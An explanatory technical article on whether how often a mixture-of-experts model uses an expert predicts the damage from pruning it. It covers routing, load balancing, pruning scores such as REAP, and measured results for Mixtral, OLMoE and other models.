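# Expert Pruning in Mixture-of-Experts Models: Does How Often an Expert Is Used Show How Much It Matters?

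## How mixture-of-experts layers route tokens, and how experts are removed

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network whose layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given token (a word or a piece of a word). In each layer, a small network called the router chooses the experts for each token. An engineer who needs to shrink such a model might run it on a sample of text, count the router's choices, and consider deleting an expert that handled only 2% of the tokens. The count shows how often the router chose that expert, but not how much the expert's output mattered for those tokens or whether another expert could have supplied the same thing. The only way to find out is to delete the expert and test the model again.

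Mixtures of experts date from 1991. Noam Shazeer and colleagues revived the design for large networks in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the de facto standard for large language models. The design is attractive because a model can have very many parameters (the numbers it learns in training) while using only as much computation per token as a much smaller model.

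### The path of a token through one layer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. The model keeps a vector for each token, called the hidden state, and every block updates it. Within a block, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single feed-forward network with N of them, called experts.

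Write u for a token's hidden state after the attention step. The router multiplies u by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert, s₁ to s_N. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

Under top-k routing, only the k experts with the highest scores process the token. Each takes u and returns an output vector E_i(u). The layer multiplies that output by the expert's gate weight g_i, sums the results over the selected experts, and adds the sum to the hidden state it started from:

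$$h = u + \sum_{i \in \mathrm{top}\text{-}k} g_i \, E_i(u)$$

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for the generic layer in slightly different symbols. In that version, a selected expert's gate weight is p_i and every other expert's is zero, so the model does not need to compute the other experts' outputs.

Because the layer adds its result to u, a token can pass through without using an expert. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) gave each expert a fixed capacity per batch. When too many tokens went to one expert, the surplus tokens (typically fewer than 1% of all tokens) skipped the layer and kept the same hidden state.

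Models differ in how they compute gate weights. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) explains that Mixtral 8x7B applies the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, so their gate weights always sum to one. In an invented example used again below, four experts A, B, C and D have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax over all four gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the router picks A and B, and under Mixtral's rule their gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

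### A few large experts or many small ones

The removal experiments use models with quite different designs. Fedus and colleagues used the simplest form of routing, which sends each token to one expert. Mixtral has 32 layers with eight large experts in each, and its router selects two per token. Dai and colleagues argued that when a layer has only a few large experts, each must store very different kinds of knowledge, and they proposed splitting them into smaller ones. Splitting each of 16 experts into four and selecting eight of 64 instead of two of 16 keeps the computation the same but raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to more than four billion. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, adopted this design for a small, fully open model. The Qwen Team (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, used 128 experts per layer. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*,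 used 384 after finding in smaller training runs that more experts lowered the loss even with the number of active parameters held fixed.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Even share of tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-Base | 128 | 1 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6.25% |
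| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 1 | 2.1% |

The last column is k divided by N, the usage frequency every expert would have if the router spread tokens evenly. This baseline affects how to read the opening case, because an expert that handles 2% of tokens is nearly idle in Mixtral but about average in Kimi K2. (Some authors, such as Jiang and colleagues, divide by the number of routing choices instead. The router makes two per token in Mixtral, so they give even use as one eighth.) Deleting one expert also removes a very different fraction of the experts in each model, since Mixtral has 256 in total, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, and Kimi K2 has about 23,000. The number of experts per layer has continued to grow, and Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 896, with 16 selected.

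Kimi K2 also has a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's scores. In the version of Dai and colleagues, shared experts have no gate weight, and their outputs are added to the sum unscaled. Shared experts are meant to hold the common knowledge that is often useful for tokens sent to different experts, which several routed experts would otherwise each have to learn. Whether this helps is disputed. Muennighoff and colleagues trained two otherwise equal models, one selecting four of 32 routed experts and one selecting three of 31 plus a shared one, and the model with the shared expert did slightly worse. A shared expert's usage is 100% by construction and carries no information about its importance, so only the routed experts' counts matter for pruning.

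### Load balancing

Without correction, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. Those experts then receive nearly all the training, improve, and attract still more tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this when they trained a model this way. At first, every token in the first layer went to a single expert. Later a second expert began to receive some, but the rest stayed practically unused, "dead weights" that occupied memory.

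The usual remedy is an extra term in the training objective, the load-balancing loss. Shazeer and colleagues had penalised the variation in load between experts. Fedus and colleagues used a simpler form that has since become common:

$$L_{\mathrm{balance}} = \alpha \, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

Here f_i is the fraction of tokens in the training batch that the router sends to expert i, P_i is the average of p_i over the same tokens, and α sets the strength of the term. If each token goes to one expert and the routing is perfectly even, f_i and P_i both equal 1/N and the loss equals α. If all tokens go to the same expert with full confidence, the loss equals αN. The fractions f_i come from counting and have no usable gradient, so training reduces the loss by changing P_i, and it pushes the router's probability down most for the busiest experts. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from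 0.1 to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01.

The loss evens out how many tokens each expert receives, but it does not include the expert's output E_i(u). Two experts that receive the same number of tokens can therefore differ in how strongly they change the hidden state, and in whether anything else in the layer could replace them. The loss also makes usage harder to interpret, since it may have pushed some tokens to an expert that didn't suit them. Muennighoff and colleagues see penalising unequal use as a drawback, because it could be useful for some experts to run more often than others, or even always, and the penalty makes this hard for a model to learn.

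The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an alternative that separates how often an expert is used from its gate weight. Each expert has a bias. After each step, training lowers the bias if the expert was overloaded and raises it if the expert was underloaded. The router adds the bias to the score when it selects experts, but computes the gate weights from the original scores. Raising an expert's bias therefore sends it more tokens without increasing its gate weight for any of them.

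The text over which traffic is balanced also matters. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compares balancing within each small slice of a batch with balancing over the whole batch. Under whole-batch balancing, some experts become very busy in one domain, and on mathematical text many experts handle more than 20% of the tokens. The Qwen3 models use this kind of balancing, so their experts may look equally busy on a broad mixture of text but very unequally busy on mathematics alone. By contrast, *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had a balancing coefficient of 0.9, ninety times that of the Switch models. Its routing is close to uniform in every layer, so ranking its experts by overall usage relies on very small differences.

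In other models, the differences in usage are large. In *MoE-Pruner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured expert usage on general web text. They found it fairly even in models that started as copies of one ordinary network, a group in which they include Mixtral, and mostly uneven in models trained from scratch, such as OLMoE. From these counts alone, they inferred that the least-used experts in the uneven models could be removed without hurting performance.

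### Pruning, skipping and merging

Engineers remove experts to save memory. Computation grows with the number of parameters used for each token, but memory grows with the total number, since the next token may need any expert. Mixtral uses 13 billion parameters per token but has to store 47 billion. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion and stores 1.04 trillion. According to *Not All Experts are Equal* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), experts account for 45 billion of Mixtral's 47 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model takes up 94 gigabytes, so it needs two 80-gigabyte graphics processors. It fits on one if two of the eight experts in every layer are removed. According to Lasby and colleagues, pruning most benefits people who serve few requests at a time, such as academic groups or users who run a model on their own machines.

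Pruning deletes experts for good, together with their rows in the router's matrix. The router then selects the top k from those that remain. In the example above, deleting A leaves B, C and D with scores 1, 0 and −1. The router now picks B and C, with gate weights 0.73 and 0.27. So the token loses A's output, but B's gate weight also rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and C, which had no part in processing this token before, now contributes. A test after the deletion measures all of this at once. Pruning methods may take the same number of experts from every layer or rank all the experts of the model in one list, which lets some layers lose more than others. Each token still passes through k experts, so pruning saves memory and does not reduce the computation per token. (The word also covers setting individual weights inside experts to zero, which is what Xie and colleagues do. Here it means the removal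 of whole experts.)

Skipping keeps every expert in memory but sometimes does not run one that the router has selected, so it saves time but not memory. Lu and colleagues skip Mixtral's second-choice expert when the ratio of its gate weight to the first choice's falls below a threshold. They set each layer's threshold to the median of this ratio on a sample of text, so about half of the sample's tokens run only one expert in that layer. As an experiment, skipping differs from pruning because it removes an expert only for tokens to which the router gave it a low weight, and no other expert replaces it.

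Merging replaces a group of experts with one new expert whose weights combine theirs. Lasby and colleagues describe two such methods. M-SMoE keeps the most-used experts as centres and assigns each remaining expert to the centre whose router scores behave most like its own. HC-SMoE groups experts by the similarity of their average outputs. Both then average the weights within each group in proportion to usage, so usage determines how much of each expert is retained. Merging experts A and B into M changes their joint part in the layer's output from g_A E_A(u) + g_B E_B(u) to (g_A + g_B) E_M(u). The router can still scale M's output up or down, but it can no longer give one token mostly A and another mostly B.

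### Calibration text and tests of the damage

Before removing experts, researchers have to measure usage, or whatever other score they rank experts by, on a sample of text called the calibration set. Lu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues each used 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web pages, because no single subject dominates it. Lu and colleagues' sequences were 2,048 tokens long, for a total of about 262,000 tokens. On that sample, an average Mixtral expert would process about 65,000 tokens, an average Kimi K2 expert about 5,500, and an expert that handles one token in a thousand about 260. Estimates are therefore least certain for rarely used experts, and a broad web sample may contain little of the text that activates them. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues instead drew 1,000 examples from each of six domains, including mathematics, coding and science. The choice of calibration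 set can change which experts are kept. When Lu and colleagues used mathematics problems instead of C4, their method kept the same set of experts in only four of Mixtral's 32 layers.

After the removal comes the test, and the simplest measure is perplexity. The model reads a text it has not been calibrated on, often Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection, and at each position assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over T tokens:

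$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to small changes, but it averages over all tokens, including the many that are easy to predict. It can be misleading after pruning. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report a case in which perplexity improved while accuracy in mathematics fell.

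Multiple-choice tests come closer to measuring what people want from a model. MMLU, for instance, has questions in 57 subjects. The testing software usually computes the probability the model assigns to each offered answer and takes the most probable as its choice, so the model doesn't write anything. Guessing scores about 25% when there are four options and 50% when there are two, so a model that falls from 70% to 50% is still well above chance on a four-option test but no better than chance on a two-option test.

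In a generative test, the model has to produce the answer itself, such as a working program or the full solution to a mathematics problem. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. A pruned model that can still pick the right answer from a list may therefore be unable to produce it. The type of test can even change which method performs better. Earlier studies found merging better than pruning on perplexity and multiple-choice questions, but Lasby and colleagues found pruning better on generative tasks.

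## Usage, output size and the effect of removal

Counting how often the router chooses each expert takes one pass over the calibration text. Measuring what the model loses without an expert takes another pass for each expert, and Kimi K2 has about 23,000 of them. Researchers therefore usually rank experts by a score they can collect in a single pass, and assume that the ranking will match the damage from removal. There are several such scores, with similar formulas and some misleading names, so it helps to write them all in one notation.

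### Scores from a single pass

Take one layer and a calibration set of T tokens. Let $X_i$ be the set of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and $n_i$ the number of tokens in that set. The expert's usage frequency is

$$f_i = \frac{n_i}{T}$$

Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, rank by the count $n_i$ itself, which gives the same order. Every selection counts as one, whether the expert's gate weight for that token was 0.9 or 0.05. The gate sum counts each selection by its weight instead. With $g_i(t)$ for the gate weight of expert i on token t, it is

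$$G_i = \sum_{t \in X_i} g_i(t)$$

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MC#*, divide this sum by T, which again does not change the order. They combine the result with usage frequency to decide how coarsely to store each expert's weights. The two scores sometimes differ in Mixtral, where one expert in an early layer had fairly low gate weights but a high usage frequency.

In *MoNE*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) define a "frequency-based" score that divides an expert's gate sum by $n_i$, the number of tokens it receives, instead of T, the total number of tokens. This gives the expert's average gate weight on the tokens it receives, which doesn't depend on how often the router picks it. An expert picked twice in a million tokens with a gate weight of 0.9 would outrank one picked constantly with a gate weight of 0.3.

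Other scores look at what the expert produces. EAN, short for expert activation norm, adds up the lengths of its output vectors, where $u_t$ is the hidden state of token t:

$$\mathrm{EAN}_i = \sum_{t \in X_i} \lVert E_i(u_t) \rVert$$

This is how Lasby and colleagues state the score. Jaiswal and colleagues, who proposed it, sum over the dimensions of the output instead. If the norm for each dimension runs over tokens, as their formula suggests, the score grows with the square root of usage rather than in proportion to it. Both versions give higher scores to experts that are used more often, and both omit the gate weight. They therefore count the full length of an expert's output vectors even if the router always multiplies them by 0.02.

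REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning), which Lasby and colleagues proposed, puts the gate weight back and takes an average over the expert's own tokens:

$$\mathrm{REAP}_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t \in X_i} g_i(t)\, \lVert E_i(u_t) \rVert$$

Lasby and colleagues deliberately divide by $n_i$. They argue that an average over all tokens may mostly reflect usage, and so lead to the deletion of specialists that the router rarely selects but that contribute a lot when selected.

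### Observation and intervention

None of these scores requires anyone to change the model. Causal contribution does. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, define it for a single token. If $L_t$ is the model's loss when it predicts the token after t, and $L_t^{(-i)}$ is the same loss with the output of expert i set to zero at t, then the contribution is

$$\delta_i(t) = L_t^{(-i)} - L_t$$

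A positive value means that the model predicts worse without the expert. A negative value, which can occur, means that it predicts better.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes questions about association from questions about intervention. Observing a model is enough to show what else tends to be true of a frequently used expert, but it may not show what would happen if that expert were removed. An expert can be used often for reasons that have little to do with its value. For instance, the load-balancing loss may have pushed tokens towards it, or it may mostly process punctuation that the model would predict equally well without it. Engmann and colleagues point out that pruning by usage, gate weight or output length relies on evidence of association to answer a question about intervention. They compare this with attention weights, which researchers had read as explanations of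 a model's predictions until experiments showed that the weights did not predict the effect of perturbing the corresponding inputs. A quantity observed in the intact model can still be an excellent predictor of the effect of removal, but only removing experts can establish that it is.

Part of the effect of removing an expert can be calculated without removing it. If an engineer sets the output of expert i to zero and changes nothing else, the layer's output for token t moves by exactly $g_i(t)\,E_i(u_t)$, a vector whose length is $g_i(t)\,\lVert E_i(u_t)\rVert$. REAP is therefore the average distance by which zeroing an expert would move the layer's output on the tokens that use it. Later layers may amplify or cancel this shift before it reaches the model's prediction, so Engmann and colleagues measure the shift and the change in loss separately. The typical size of the shift also varies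 with depth (in OLMoE it was 41 times larger in the last layer than in the first), so lengths from different layers are hard to compare in a single list.

*TENP* (He, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) describes another way a large output can have little effect. An expert that roughly copies its input may have long output vectors and large gate weights but hardly change the direction of the hidden state. The paper's score multiplies each gate-times-length term by one minus the cosine similarity between the expert's input and output, then sums over tokens. This added factor is close to zero for such an expert. The result is still an observed score, but it penalises near-copies, which length alone would overrate.

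### Usage times contribution per use

Let $\Delta L_i$ be the rise in average loss per token, over all T tokens, when expert i alone is missing. If the removal affects only the tokens that use the expert, then

$$\Delta L_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in X_i} \delta_i(t) = \frac{n_i}{T} \cdot \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t \in X_i} \delta_i(t) = f_i \, c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution per use. Total contribution equals usage frequency times contribution per use. The condition at the start is not quite true of a transformer, because attention carries a changed hidden state on to later tokens. The identity survives if $c_i$ stands for the whole rise in loss divided by the number of uses, wherever in the text that rise occurs.

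A usage count supplies the first factor and leaves out the second. Suppose the router uses expert i more often than expert j, and both have a positive contribution per use. Usage then ranks the two correctly as long as

$$\frac{c_j}{c_i} < \frac{f_i}{f_j}$$

Usage is a safe guide to an expert's total contribution if contribution per use is roughly equal across experts or rises with usage, and it can remain so if contribution per use falls modestly as usage rises. It ranks two experts wrongly when the less-used one's lead in contribution per use is proportionally larger than the other's lead in tokens received. For example, if one expert receives 6% of tokens and another 5%, the second contributes more overall if its contribution per use is more than 20% higher. When all experts receive nearly the same number of tokens, the ranking depends almost entirely on contribution per use, which usage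 counts don't measure. Usage is more likely to give the right ranking when traffic is very uneven.

Each of the observed scores amounts to a different guess about $c_i$.

| Score | Includes usage? | What it uses in place of contribution per use |
|---|---|---|
| Usage frequency | Yes | The same constant for every expert |
| Gate sum | Yes | Average gate weight |
| EAN | Yes | Average output length |
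| Summed gate weight × output length | Yes | Average of gate weight × output length |
| REAP | No | Average of gate weight × output length |

REAP estimates how much an expert matters on the tokens that use it, but omits how often it is used. That looks like a mistake if the goal is to estimate total loss on text like the calibration set, because an expert that matters greatly on two tokens in a million will outrank one that matters moderately on half of them. The choice makes more sense if the calibration set poorly represents what users will ask for. The two tokens in a million may come from a subject that the set barely covers, and such tokens will be common for a user who works in that subject.

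### An invented example

Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each of 1,000 tokens to exactly one of them. The numbers are invented, and these experts are unrelated to A, B, C and D in the earlier routing example. Loss is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the loss rises by 0.01 nats, the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability than before. A rise of 2.0 nats reduces that probability to about 14% of its earlier value.

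| Expert | Tokens | Nats lost per use | Total nats lost | Share of the summed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.01 | 5 | 9% |
| B | 300 | 0.01 | 3 | 5% |
| C | 180 | 0.05 | 9 | 16% |
| D | 20 | 2.0 | 40 | 70% |

Each total is the effect of removing that expert alone. D receives 2% of the traffic but accounts for about 70% of the summed effect, because it contributes 200 times as much per use as A, while A is used only 25 times as often. Deleting the least-used expert first would therefore remove D, the expert with the largest effect. Ranking the four experts by usage puts only one of the six pairs, A and B, in the right order.

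The damage would also be easy to overlook. Removing D increases the average loss by 0.04 nats per token, which raises a perplexity of 10 to about 10.4. Nearly all of the harm falls on 20 tokens. If those tokens are operators in program code, the code may no longer run.

Now suppose A and B can stand in for each other. If only one is removed, the other handles its tokens almost as well, so the loss per use is only 0.01 nats. If both are removed, the remaining experts cannot replace them, and the loss rises by 0.8 nats on each of their 800 tokens, or 640 nats in total. Adding up the losses from the two single removals would give only 8 nats.

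Suppose an engineer has to delete two of the four experts. Based on the effect of removing each expert separately, the engineer would delete A and B, which actually raises the loss by 640 nats. Based on usage, the engineer would delete C and D, which raises it by 49 nats if their effects simply add. The usage ranking therefore leaves the better model, even though it orders five of the six pairs wrongly. On the same assumption, the best choice is B and C, which raises the loss by 12 nats. Removing A raises the loss by 5 nats while B is present but by 637 once B is gone, because an expert's causal contribution always depends on which other experts remain. Experiments that remove experts in groups are needed to show whether real experts overlap this much.

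### Zeroing, renormalising and rerouting

The effect of removing an expert depends on what replaces it. The example assumed that the router sends A's tokens to B after A is removed. If the experimenter had instead set A's output to zero and left the routing unchanged, no expert would have processed those 500 tokens, and the measured loss per use would probably have been higher.

Return to the token with router scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, for which a top-2 router picks A and B. Mixtral normalises its gate weights to sum to one, whereas OLMoE uses the raw softmax probabilities, which sum to less. If A becomes unavailable, there are at least four ways to continue, and they give these weights:

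| What happens to the token | Model with normalised weights | Model with raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | A 0.73, B 0.27 | A 0.64, B 0.24 |
| Zeroing: A's output becomes zero | B 0.27 | B 0.24 |
| Renormalising: survivors' weights scaled to sum to one | B 1.00 | B 1.00 |
| Rerouting under the model's own rule | B 0.73, C 0.27 | B 0.67, C 0.24 |
| Rerouting with the original probabilities | B 0.24, C 0.09 | B 0.24, C 0.09 |

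Zeroing comes closest to the definition of causal contribution because it leaves everything else unchanged. Pruning a model normally causes rerouting under the model's own rule. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, tested how much this difference matters. They disabled the same sets of experts in all four ways in five instruction-tuned models, including two from IBM's Granite family. Each set consisted of the half of the experts in every layer with the lowest activation on 128 sequences from C4. The table gives the resulting perplexity on WikiText-2.

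| Model | Weights in training | Intact | Zeroing | Renormalising | Rerouting, own rule | Rerouting, original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Raw | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Raw | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | Normalised | 7.9 | 113 | 74.0 | 44.3 | 10,302 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | Normalised | 9.2 | 256 | 187 | 73.3 | 4,096 |
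| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Normalised | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, zeroing and renormalising leave the same experts in place and differ only in the scale of the surviving weights. One gives a perplexity of 17 and the other a perplexity of more than a quarter of a million. Cheng and colleagues explain this by the sum of the gate weights. Training has adapted the model to a certain proportion between the hidden state and the weighted outputs that the layer adds to it. Suppose the selected experts' weights summed to m before the removal, and the disabled ones held $m_D$ of that. Renormalising multiplies every surviving contribution by

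$$\frac{1}{m - m_D}$$

For the token above, in a model with raw probabilities, that factor is about 4.2, and the same thing happens in layer after layer. In the three models with normalised weights, raw probabilities instead make the experts' share of the sum too small, and the last column contains the worst result for each. In all five models, the rule used in training predicted which method would do most harm.

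A further experiment with OLMoE supports this explanation because it removed no experts. Cheng and colleagues let the router select 16 experts per token instead of the eight used in training. Perplexity stayed at 10.75 with the model's own weights and rose to 88.76 when they scaled the weights to sum to one. With only two experts per token, where the scaling factor is larger, perplexity was 55.66 with the model's own weights and 105,420 with the scaled weights.

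Even the two methods closest to normal practice, zeroing and rerouting under the model's own rule, give different estimates of how much a removal harms the model. OLMoE does better with rerouting (a perplexity of 233, against 799 with zeroing), while DeepSeek-V2-Lite does better with zeroing (17.2, against 45.2 with rerouting). The replacement experts may not be the main problem in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because rerouting with the original probabilities chooses replacements by the same rule but gives them smaller weights, and its perplexity of 16.6 is about as good as that of zeroing.

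These results make it harder to compare usage with other scores. When a quarter of OLMoE's experts were disabled and the remaining ones renormalised, perplexity was 7,086 for the set chosen by usage frequency, 7,890 for the set chosen by activation, and 10,203 to 12,873 for random sets. The scaling had already ruined the model, so the similarity of these figures does not mean that the choice of experts hardly matters. When half of the experts in Granite-3.1-3B were zeroed, the choice mattered a great deal: perplexity was 113 for the set with the lowest activation and 11,428 to 93,759 for random sets. The test used can also hide differences. When half of OLMoE's experts were disabled, MMLU accuracy was close to chance under zeroing, renormalising and rerouting, although perplexity ranged from 233 to 16,073.

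### How REAP approximates the error

Lasby and colleagues derive their score from the error that pruning causes in a layer's output. They assume normalised gate weights. Take a token that uses expert j, and suppose first that the survivors are renormalised and no replacement comes in. Write y for the weighted sum of the experts' outputs before the deletion and y′ for the sum after it:

$$y = g_j E_j + \sum_{k \neq j} g_k E_k \qquad\qquad y' = \frac{1}{1-g_j}\sum_{k \neq j} g_k E_k$$

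Subtracting one from the other gives

$$y - y' = g_j E_j - \frac{g_j}{1-g_j}\sum_{k \neq j} g_k E_k$$

The first term is the output the layer loses, and the second comes from the increased weights of the remaining experts. REAP keeps the length of the first term, $g_j \lVert E_j \rVert$, and drops the second. If $g_j$ is small, $1 - g_j$ is close to one and the remaining experts' weights barely change. With eight equal gate weights, deleting one expert raises each of the other weights by a seventh. In the Mixtral-style example, deleting the expert with gate weight 0.73 multiplies the other's weight by 3.7, so dropping the second term is a much rougher approximation.

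Small gate weights do not justify the step on their own, though. Since the sum divided by 1 − $g_j$ is just y′, the error simplifies to

$$y - y' = g_j\,(E_j - y')$$

and a small $g_j$ shrinks both parts equally. For the second part to be minor, y′ must be short compared with $E_j$. That is plausible when y′ averages many outputs that point in different directions, and less so in Mixtral, where it is the output of one other expert. Lasby and colleagues set the rescaling aside for a different reason, namely that it changes the length of the survivors' combined output but not its direction.

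In actual pruning, the router also brings in a replacement, expert i, with a weight $g_i'$ no larger than $g_j$. The main error is then the difference between the old contribution and the new one, and it has an upper bound:

$$\lVert g_j E_j - g_i' E_i \rVert \le g_j\left(\lVert E_j \rVert + \lVert E_i \rVert\right)$$

The replacement for expert j differs from token to token, so a score for expert j cannot easily include the length of the replacement's output. Lasby and colleagues instead use the part of the error they can measure, $g_j\lVert E_j\rVert$. Pruning experts with a low value avoids most of this known error, and a low gate weight also limits the unknown part.

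Because this is an upper bound, a high REAP score does not guarantee that removing the expert will hurt the model. The simplified error is zero whenever the expert's output $E_j$ equals y′, the output of the rest of the layer, however long the vector and however large the gate weight. The score does not account for this redundancy. It also bounds only the error at the layer's output, not the resulting change in the loss.

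### Routing in the pruned model

Deleting experts from a single layer cannot reduce the usage of those that remain, provided the hidden states entering the layer stay the same. An expert that was among the top k for a token is still among the top k after others are deleted. Average usage per remaining expert rises, because the router still selects k experts for each token, but from a smaller set.

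He and colleagues counted how often each expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite was selected before and after pruning. Some surviving experts became much busier, but others received fewer tokens than before, and a few that the router had previously selected received none. The changes were larger in deep layers. Deleting experts from a layer cannot by itself reduce the number of tokens its surviving experts receive, so the losses must come from changed inputs. Pruning the early layers alters the hidden states, and the later routers then score them differently. He and colleagues also measured the distance between each layer's output and that of the intact model. It grew through most of the network, then dropped sharply at the last layer.

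Usage frequencies from calibration describe the model before pruning, and an expert kept because of its heavy traffic may end up idle afterwards. TENP, proposed by He and colleagues, avoids much of this problem by keeping every expert available to the router and removing individual neurons from the less important ones, which left selection frequencies almost unchanged. With 60% of its routed-expert parameters kept, DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 52.0 on five tests of mathematics, coding and science, compared with 53.0 for the intact model and 46.2 after whole experts were deleted using a related score. Stable routing may explain part of TENP's advantage over deleting whole experts, but TENP also leaves more parameters in the deeper layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of routing.

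### Replacing an expert with a constant

An expert can also be used often and have outputs with a large norm, even though those outputs vary little from token to token. Zhang and colleagues base their pruning method on this possibility. They replace an expert with a "novice", a single stored vector equal to the expert's average output $\bar{E}_i$ over the tokens that used it. The router still selects the novice and multiplies it by the usual gate weight, so no token goes to a different expert in that layer. On each use, the layer loses only the gate-weighted difference between the expert's actual output and its average, $g_i(t)\,(E_i(u_t) - \bar{E}_i)$.

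Output length does not separate the two parts. The mean squared length of an expert's outputs splits exactly into a constant part and a varying part:

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t \in X_i}\lVert E_i(u_t)\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{E}_i\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t \in X_i}\lVert E_i(u_t) - \bar{E}_i\rVert^2$$

An expert's EAN and REAP scores can be high because of either the constant part of its output or the part that varies with the input. But keeping the constant part would take only 4,096 numbers in Mixtral, whereas the whole expert has about 176 million parameters.

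Zhang and colleagues identify an expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite that has high usage but low output variance across three different tasks. Their score multiplies a measure of output variance by the expert's average gate weight when selected. Neither factor includes usage, so a heavily used expert can still score low. When they used this score to replace a quarter of the experts with constants, average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests fell from 71.89% to 71.75% in Qwen2-57B-A14B and from 66.63% to 61.04% in OLMoE. They did not replace the heavily used, near-constant expert on its own, so these averages do not show how that one replacement would affect accuracy. It could have little effect because the expert's output varies little, even if zeroing the expert would reduce accuracy much more by removing a constant that later layers rely on.

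## Pruning by usage in Mixtral

Engineers pruned translation models by usage, keeping the most active experts and deleting the rest, before anyone tried it on a general language model. As Lu and colleagues explain, a system that translates only some languages has little need for the experts that handle the others. A general language model has no experts that are so obviously unneeded, and in 2024 Lu and colleagues tested whether usage was still a good way to choose which ones to delete.

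The researchers pruned Mixtral 8x7B and its Instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions, from eight experts per layer to six or four. They tried three ways of choosing which experts to delete: removing those used least on text from C4, removing experts at random, and searching every possible set of remaining experts for the one that best preserved each layer's output.

### Searching every combination

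The search first runs the intact model on the calibration set and stores the inputs and outputs of every mixture-of-experts layer. It then takes each layer separately and tries every possible set of survivors. There are 28 such sets when six experts stay and 70 when four stay. For a set C, the search deletes the other experts, passes the stored inputs X through the reduced layer $M_C$, and compares the result with the output of the original layer M. It keeps the set with the lowest reconstruction error:

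$$\min_{|C|=r} \lVert M_C(X) - M(X) \rVert_F$$

Here r is the number of experts kept, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences over every token and dimension. The error reflects the output of the experts that replace the pruned ones. If two experts can replace each other, the search measures a small error when one is removed and a large error when both are. A score that rates each expert separately cannot show this.

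The procedure took about 30 minutes to choose six experts to keep in each layer and 90 minutes to choose four. It is practical only because Mixtral has so few experts per layer. Choosing 96 experts out of 128 would mean comparing about 10³⁰ sets in each layer.

The search also treats each layer as if all the others were intact. Lu and colleagues tried a version that prunes the layers in order, giving each one the inputs it will receive after the earlier deletions. This raised average accuracy slightly with six experts (64.48%, against 64.22%) but lowered it with four (57.53%, against 59.57%). They suspect that this version fits the small calibration set too closely.

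### Usage against chance

Lu and colleagues tested the pruned models, without retraining, on eight multiple-choice tests. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Experts kept | Average: random | Average: usage | Average: search | MMLU: random | MMLU: usage | MMLU: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 67.58 | 67.58 | 67.58 | 67.88 | 67.88 | 67.88 |
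| Base | 6 | 63.04 | 60.77 | 64.22 | 60.77 | 55.18 | 58.72 |
| Base | 4 | 56.41 | 55.83 | 59.57 | 49.23 | 41.48 | 47.30 |
| Instruct | 8 | 69.98 | 69.98 | 69.98 | 68.87 | 68.87 | 68.87 |
| Instruct | 6 | 67.03 | 65.48 | 67.45 | 62.70 | 58.89 | 62.47 |
| Instruct | 4 | 61.15 | 60.92 | 63.88 | 53.68 | 47.03 | 52.75 |

Pruning by usage has the lowest average in all four comparisons. Lu and colleagues conclude only that it might not always work well. Random pruning, which ignores usage counts, gave better models, but this baseline looks unreliable, so the result is weak evidence that the counts are worthless or misleading.

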